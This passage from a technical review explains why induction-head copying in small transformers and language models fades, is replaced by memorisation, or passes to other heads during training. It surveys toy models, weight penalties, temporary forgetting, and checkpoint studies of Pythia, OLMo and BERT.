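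An induction circuit requires the first-layer heads to attend from each label to the image before it. During the shift, these heads start attending from each label to itself instead. Singh and colleagues suspect that they now turn each label into something like a typical image of its class. The second layer could then still compare the query with the information stored at each label. They couldn't directly check what the first layer writes.

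There is better evidence that the second layer hardly changes. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints behaved as before, except those from the first plateau. When they fixed the first layer at its state from one checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The second-layer heads therefore survive, but they stop being induction heads in the strict sense, because they no longer depend on which image came before the label.

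### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

Copying seems to need help from constrained recall, the strategy that later replaces it. A new model trained on sequences whose labels changed at random, so that only copying could work, stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the fixed second layer of a model that had ended training using constrained recall.

That second layer had been through a copying phase, which might explain why it was so useful. The researchers therefore trained another model on sequences it could solve only by constrained recall, so it never learned to copy. Its second layer still made copying possible, but only when they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that, the layer wasn't developed enough, and after that it had probably specialised too far.

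Copying appears only if it forms while constrained recall is still developing. The group took checkpoints from the model that had learned only constrained recall and continued training on sequences that also allowed copying. Copying did not appear when they started from late checkpoints, but it appeared and then faded as usual when they started from early ones. This may explain why Chan and colleagues found data on which copying never appeared.

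Two other explanations failed in tests. Constrained recall developed almost normally when the researchers stopped the first layer from attending to previous tokens, so copying isn't a necessary step toward it. When they removed the three first-layer heads that had supported copying and retrained from the same starting weights, copying appeared slightly later using other heads, so it doesn't depend on a lucky set of starting weights either.

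The group summarise the interaction in a toy model with four vectors. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and constrained recall needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2.$$

Both strategies use $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer, so progress on one helps the other. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, which represents the competition for the first layer. The vector $d$ has 160 numbers and the others have 20 each, so $d$ takes longer to learn.

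If $\mu$ is positive, perfect copying still leaves a loss of $\mu E_2$, which the model can reduce only by learning constrained recall. The slow growth of $d$ then pushes $a$ back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, perfect copying brings the loss to zero, so increasing $d$ cannot reduce it further. In simulations with $\mu = 0$, copying persisted.

### A data change that stops the fading

In a real model, $\mu$ could be positive because copying may always leave slightly more error than constrained recall. Copying requires the model to recognise two different drawings as the same character, while constrained recall compares the query with a label that never varies.

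To remove this disadvantage, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so constrained recall was as hard as before. Copying now appeared and stayed, as the toy model had predicted. With the same change, copying also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer model from the 2023 experiments. This result is less conclusive, because copying had only partly faded by the end of the comparison run without identical images.

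The change makes the task more like text, where repeated items are usually identical tokens. By this argument, copying should last longer in language models, although it is also less reliable there.

It's also hard to know when a model's strategy is final. When the two-layer model had MLPs and was trained on 12,800 classes with only five drawings each, copying faded and later came back.

### Smaller weights or slower learning

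Researchers have proposed several explanations for why memorising develops late and then replaces copying. In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested whether the size of the weights matters. The idea came from *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later switches to a general rule. A penalty on large weights can encourage that switch, so it might also keep copying from fading.

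With a moderate penalty, copying no longer declined during the run, and recall appeared and then faded instead. The group conclude that copying needs smaller weights than recall. With a stronger penalty, copying faded again but recall never developed, so the model was probably too constrained to do either well. Copying still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalised the MLPs or the network that reads the images.

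Weight size explains why a penalty protects copying, but not why copying fades without one. In 2023, the group suggested that copying fades because softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong positions, so the match is never perfect. Their later experiment with identical images suggests that it fades because different drawings are hard to match.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the fading by the speed of learning. In their simplified model, an attention head copies labels with strength $w$ and an MLP memorises them, and the two scores add up. Let $\phi$ be the MLP's score for the right label and $c$ the average of $e^{-\phi}$ over the items, so $c$ shrinks as the MLP memorises more of them. Once copying works, the loss is approximately

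$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on the head's weight. The factor $e^{-w}$ also multiplies the MLP's gradient, so copying slows memorising down a great deal without stopping it.

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\,e^{w} = c/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value used in the simulation, $w$ is about 5.2 when $c$ is 1, and memorising is then about 190 times slower. When $c$ has fallen to 0.01, $w$ is 1.7, and at 0.0001 it is 0.09. The head shrinks because its benefit no longer justifies the penalty on a large $w$.

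Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and copying stays. In the small transformer, copying also faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention head than on the MLP. The theory also predicts how the loss on new items rises as the loss on memorised items falls, and the runs where copying faded matched this closely.

This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, whose models lost the ability to copy even without a penalty, but the data may explain the difference. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the matching item in the context is always an exact copy of the query, the same condition that made copying last in the two-layer transformer. Memorising has little advantage with exact copies unless a penalty discourages using the attention head, whereas it has an advantage from the start when the drawings vary.

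### Trading loss against complexity

Memorising has a clearer advantage on sequences with random statistics. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 fixed Markov chains with ten symbols. As in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a model can either estimate the chain from pair counts or recognise one it has memorised. Recognising a memorised chain gives a lower training loss but does badly on new chains.

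With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped at about 600 updates, when induction heads formed. It then began to rise again, while the error on the training chains did not. The group could reconstruct the training tables from the model's MLP neurons after the model went back to memorising, but not while it was using induction heads.

Park and colleagues described each model's predictions as a weighted mixture of four strategies. Each strategy uses either symbol counts or pair counts, and either estimates the chain or retrieves a known one. Although they fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, the mixture predicted the rise and fall of performance on new chains. It describes fading as a gradual shift between strategies, but it doesn't explain why the shift happens when it does.

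Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They assume that a model combines two predictors, one that has memorised the exact set of training tasks and one that uses only the distribution they came from. The balance between the two shifts during training as it would for a Bayesian who prefers simple solutions. This is the same trade-off between loss and complexity as in the free-energy formula, so the simpler general predictor leads at first and the memorising one overtakes it as data accumulate. With three fitted constants, this account reproduces a transformer's predictions almost perfectly throughout training, without using the transformer's weights.

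The account predicts that the time until fading grows faster than the number of tasks. In a simplified calculation, if doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity of memorising them and reduces the advantage in loss from memorising by a quarter, then memorising needs $2/0.75$, or about 2.7, times as much data to catch up. Wurgaft and colleagues report that their models followed this kind of trend. The prediction also agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that more classes make the decline gentler.

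### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is an early, incomplete version of the memorising one. They use the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, in which a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $\beta$, defines each task and the context contains $L$ examples. Their learner is *kernel regression*, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. It fits the simplest parts of its target first, which here are the terms with the fewest factors multiplied together.

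The simplest useful term multiplies the new input by the average of all training tasks, $\mu$. The next useful terms have three factors and depend on $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of each output times its input. On average this sum is proportional to $\beta$, so it reveals the hidden task. The learner's average guess at this stage is

$$\hat\beta \approx \mu + \frac{L}{L+d+1}\,(\beta - \mu).$$

With 16 examples and lists of 8 numbers, the fraction is $16/25$, so the guess goes 64% of the way from the average task to the true one. The formula doesn't depend on individual training tasks, so it works on new tasks too. Ridge regression, the best general method, does nearly the same.

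The remaining terms have more factors and depend on finer details of the training set, such as whether the tasks lean to one side (skewness) or include unusually extreme ones (kurtosis). Learning these terms pulls each guess toward the nearest training task, which lowers the training loss but worsens predictions for new tasks. By this account, good performance on new tasks is a form of underfitting, and it fades because the learner gets better at its training objective.

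Turnbull and Simon checked this with random-feature networks, in which training changes only the output weights. Error on new tasks was lowest after around a million sequences and rose after about ten million. Another run used only four training tasks, chosen so that their average was zero and they varied equally in every direction. After a billion sequences, the network still handled new tasks well.

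### Evidence that separates the explanations

The random-feature networks have no attention heads, and their features never change, so fading can't require an induction circuit. Such a circuit also has no use in one of the tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, where the model predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The order of the draws carries no information, so counting colours is enough, yet models still moved from the general solution to memorising. The shared layers that Singh and colleagues found can explain how copying starts and which heads change in their transformer, but not fading in general.

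The explanations also differ on whether copying slows memorising. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying greatly slows memorising, so preventing copying should make memorising much faster. But when Singh and colleagues blocked copying in their two-layer transformer, constrained recall developed at nearly its usual pace. The transformer has no MLPs and both strategies share its second layer, so it violates Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two circuits are separate. Their explanation may hold only when that assumption does.

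The evidence about model width is inconsistent. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider models trained on image sequences kept copying longer. Width did not consistently help models trained on sequences that only copying could solve, but it did help models that could only use recall. They concluded that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream and that a wider stream reduces the competition. Park and colleagues found the opposite on Markov chains. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the induction strategy appeared, probably because it memorised sooner. Neither explanation accounts for both results, though the effect of width may depend on how much there is to memorise.

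Turnbull and Simon tested whether the number of tasks alone determines when a model moves toward memorising. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 regression tasks, one with ordinary kurtosis, one with 30% of that and one with none. All three models first learned the general solution. The model with ordinary kurtosis moved toward memorising first, the one with less kurtosis followed later, and the one with none kept the general solution until the end of the run. If only the number of tasks mattered, all three would have shifted at the same time. The theory predicts that the last model would eventually memorise through still finer details, but the run was too short to test this.

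The accounts based on speed and complexity also predict that in-context learning eventually fades however many tasks there are, whereas Gibson and colleagues found signs of a capacity limit on the number of tasks, above which the induction head stays. They point out a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images. These models generalise early in training and memorise later. Memorisation starts later when the training set is larger, and never starts if the set is too large for the model. Training a model for longer can reveal a late decline, but it can't rule out a decline after the run ends.

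### Methods for keeping both abilities

Ideally, a language model uses the context for rare words and its memory for common ones. In the labelling experiments, a weight penalty preserved copying from the context but left little or no recall from memory. Stopping training early on data with Zipfian frequencies gave some copying and some recall, but the right stopping point differs for every set-up.

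In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tried resetting some of a model's weights. They first made the test for in-context learning stricter by replacing a word's embedding with random numbers, so that the model has learned nothing about the word and must rely on the rest of the sentence. They call success on this test *structural* in-context learning. In their artificial task, a small model reads phrases with a noun, "is" and an adjective, decides whether a query word is a noun or an adjective, and then writes out the words in a matching pattern. One word in ten can be either, and without these ambiguous words the model never learned to use the context.

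Structural in-context learning appeared early and then disappeared under every distribution of word frequencies the group used. The ordinary kind, with trained embeddings, usually survived to some degree. The group also reports a similar early loss of the structural kind in public language models. A penalty on large weights did not protect the structural kind, although it had protected the ordinary kind in the 2023 experiments.

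A technique called *active forgetting* preserved the models' structural in-context learning. It resets the word embeddings to random values repeatedly during training, so the model can't rely on what they store. But the models also lost any preference for recall, even for the most common words. Anand and colleagues then limited the resets to an initial part of training, which they call *temporary forgetting*. These models used recall for common words and the context for rare ones, and they handled unseen random embeddings almost perfectly.

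The group searched for the best length and frequency of resets for each word distribution, so we don't know how well one setting would work elsewhere. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 with a version of the method, the model learned to use unfamiliar tokens in a simple logic task. The method works because the embeddings store most of what these models would otherwise recall. In the image-labelling tasks, the associations are in attention heads or MLPs, so resetting embeddings might do little to stop copying from fading.

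## Induction heads that weaken or are replaced in language models

In small tasks, copying fades when the model learns another way to lower the same loss. It is harder to tell whether this happens in models trained on text, because three changes can look alike. The model may lose the ability to copy. A single head may lose its induction pattern while the model copies as well as before. Or other heads may take over the copying, which is called turnover.

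### Does the ability last?

The best-known sign that induction heads persist in language models is that the in-context learning score Olsson and colleagues measured stayed nearly constant after the phase change. The score should shrink if induction heads stopped working and nothing replaced them, but it could also stay constant if another mechanism had taken over.

Experiments that remove heads from fully trained models make that less likely. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the loss-based score depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found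 the same in three models of about 3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Removing induction heads also did more damage later in the text, as expected if they copy from a context that keeps growing.

In seven Pythia models, the average induction score of the strongest 2% of heads rose sharply around update 1,000, then levelled off or declined slightly until training ended at update 143,000. The scores didn't collapse even though training lasted more than 100 times as long as the heads took to appear. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer, constrained recall had replaced copying after about seven times as long as the heads took to appear. The comparison is rough because text contains far more to memorise, and most explanations of fading predict that this lengthens the delay.

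### A test of fading on text

Anand and colleagues looked for fading in public BERT models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They used a small classifier to test whether vectors from a middle layer distinguished nouns from adjectives in saved checkpoints from three random starts.

The test sentences followed the pattern "The dog is happy". In one version, random numbers replaced the embeddings of "dog" and "happy", as in the group's test on artificial phrases. Accuracy on this version rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Another version swapped the two words, as in "The happy is dog". The models tended to classify the words by their position early in training, and by their usual part of speech later. Pythia 1.4B also lost accuracy on random embeddings early in training.

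This is good evidence that one kind of in-context learning fades in models trained on text, but it is not evidence about induction heads, because the task is to recognise a grammatical role rather than copy a token. Training may also put little pressure on a model to handle embeddings it never encounters. The usual induction test puts familiar tokens in a random order, so a model could pass it and still fail this one.

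Anand and colleagues cite reports that otherwise capable language models give bizarre answers when asked to repeat a token that was very rare in training. The induction mechanism may work for tokens in any order, but only if training has given them usable embeddings.

### Different heads at the beginning and the end

Xu found strong induction heads throughout training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but they were often not the same heads. Xu tested every head separately at each checkpoint, then used the Jaccard index to compare the heads that passed at formation with those that passed at the end of training. The index is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

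Xu's counts for Pythia imply five strong induction heads at formation and three at the end of training, with two strong at both points. The overlap is therefore two out of six distinct heads, or 0.33. It was 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

The same index can result from different changes. In Pythia, three heads dropped out and one joined. OLMo lost none and ended with three, so its index of 0.33 reflects growth from one head to three rather than replacement.

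The clearest losses are in OLMoE, where the two heads that were strongest at formation fell from scores of 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1. In Xu's 256-token sequences, a score of 165 means a head puts roughly 40% of its attention on the right token, and a score of 3 means about 1%. Meanwhile, another head in the model rose from 25 to 165.

Xu's threshold of 50 matters more for some heads than others. One OLMo head that formed late finished at 56, so a slightly stricter threshold would exclude it. The collapse of the two OLMoE heads would show up at any reasonable threshold. When Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

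By contrast, heads that became attention sinks stayed sinks in all three models, at every threshold, so turnover does not affect all attention patterns equally.

The evidence comes from a single author's preprint and one training run per model. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model but had only eight for OLMoE. With so few, a head could gain and lose the pattern between two checkpoints undetected. Chance also seems to influence which heads form the circuit. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu identified a separate circuit in each of six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, where the runs differed only in random seed.

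### Removing the heads that lost the pattern

A head can stop looking like an induction head and still contribute to copying. Xu tested this by removing heads and measuring how often the model correctly predicted B after the second A. At formation, removing the heads that would later lose the pattern reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE. By the end of training, the effect depended on what the heads had turned into.

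| Head | Induction score, formation to end | Where it attends at the end | Change in accuracy when removed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three heads together | Strongest: 164 to about 50 | First token | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, layer 10, head 2 | 59 to 20 | First token | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE, layer 6, head 1 | 156 to 1 | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, layer 3, head 15 | Never above 1 | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.2 points |

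The heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered. The OLMoE head that became a duplicate-token head, attending from the second A to the first, still mattered, as did the layer 3 head, which had always been a duplicate-token head. Removing random heads from layer 3 lowered performance by only about 0.5 points. A search for induction patterns alone would miss both duplicate-token heads.

Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of a token is one of the steps of induction. This is true of the pointer-arithmetic version in GPT-2, but not of the version that uses a previous-token head. OLMoE cannot use the pointer-arithmetic version because it has rotary attention, following the design of Meta's Llama models. The removal experiments therefore show that duplicate-token heads help OLMoE copy, but not how. Perhaps the heads mark the current token as a repeat for later layers.

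The accuracy figures also raise doubts about Xu's conclusion that the ability itself is stable. Removing heads at formation lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so accuracy on this test must have been at least about 10% then. By the end of training it had fallen by half or more, to about 4 to 5%, even though the models still had strong induction heads.

The drop may reflect the test more than copying in general. Each sequence contains a single earlier A among random filler, so the match is only one token long. Copying after a one-token match is usually wrong in real text, as Aoyama and colleagues found in their web corpus. A well-trained model might therefore copy only after a longer match, and some induction heads in GPT-2 Small seem to specialise in longer matches. Nobody has checked whether this explains the drop.

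### Induction heads that take on another job

Some induction heads become function vector heads later in training. These heads carry a summary of the task shown in a few-shot prompt to the position where the model predicts the answer.

To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used prompts with 10 solved examples and shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function vector score.

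Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Function vector heads appeared much later than induction heads, at about update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of the heads that ended with high function vector scores began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction.

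They propose two explanations. In the first, a head learns induction on the way to the more useful function vector mechanism, and loses it once that mechanism develops. This fits the order of events and the fact that heads change from induction to function vectors but not the reverse. It doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. In the second, the head does both jobs at once, and its induction score falls only because it now attends to more kinds of positions. If so, function vector heads with no induction role should matter less, but removing them substantially reduced few-shot accuracy.

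Researchers could test the stepping-stone explanation by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest an experiment like this. Several groups have already suppressed induction during training, so the first step is feasible.

Some of the heads that Xu counted as lost could have started to carry task information. Xu sorted heads only by where they attend on random sequences, which would not show whether a head carries task information.

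### The same steps, carried out by other heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model changes its method when its heads change. They tested Pythia models on four simple tasks throughout their 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

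In the finished models, this takes three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

In Pythia 160M, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost its role near the end of training, just as a head six layers later strengthened. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

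To check whether the method had changed, the group measured how much each step depended on the heads thought to carry it out. They disabled those heads' connections and divided the resulting loss in performance by the loss from disabling all the connections that could feed the same step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable from the time the circuit formed until the end of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

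This supports the idea that a function can outlast the heads that perform it. The evidence is weaker for induction heads in particular, because the clearest replacements involved other kinds of heads. All the models also came from one family, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow several methods, and a model could switch between them.

The first step may help explain Xu's duplicate-token heads. In this circuit, induction heads and duplicate-token heads send the same kind of information to the same later heads, so a head that changed from one pattern to the other could remain useful to the rest of the network. Tigges and colleagues didn't trace any head through that change.

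They do not establish how the replacement works. Several heads may already share the function, as in the small image task, where seven weaker heads could make up for the loss of the strongest. One of the others could then take over without anything new forming.

Kapl and colleagues describe another way the list of induction heads can change. They trained a model that started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers. Each duplication also copied the attention heads, which then trained separately. Of the 12 strongest induction heads at the end, 10 descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. One of those two was no longer among the 12, so a simple comparison of the lists would count it as lost, even though its score was still high and three of its copies were among the 12.

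### Why text might keep copying useful

Fading needs something to replace copying, and on text that replacement would have to predict the tokens that copying now predicts.

Memorisation can't replace copying for many tokens, because associations such as a character's surname often hold only within one document. Copying still lowers the loss on these tokens, so training continues to reinforce it. The same circuit can copy any token, so this could also preserve copying for tokens the model has memorised.

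Kapl and colleagues isolated this difference in experiments with images. When each character kept its label throughout training, copying rose and then declined as recall improved, as in earlier work. When the labels changed with every sequence, memorising didn't help, and all four kinds of model they tested reached nearly 100% accuracy at copying by a million updates. The task is an extreme case, since text mixes associations that last with ones that hold only within one document.

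Other features of text probably also help prevent this fading. Exact repeats stopped it in Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, copying peaked higher and declined more gradually when more of the training sequences were bursty. Text may also contain too much to memorise, as the largest sets of transition tables apparently did in Gibson and colleagues' experiments.

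Partial fading is still possible. In the BERT models, the benefit of context shrank for both common and rare words, but faster for common ones, presumably because common words' embeddings get far more updates. (Some of that decline may only mean that the embeddings already contained the answer, so context had less to add.) A language model might likewise come to rely on memory for familiar phrases while still copying unfamiliar names.

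The average in-context learning score could easily miss a shift like this, and so could a prefix-matching score, which measures where a head attends but not how much the model relies on it. A better test would measure copying accuracy at many checkpoints, separately for common and rare tokens and for short and long matches. If accuracy fell only after single-token matches, the model would be getting more selective about when to copy, but if it also fell after long matches, the model would be losing the ability to copy.
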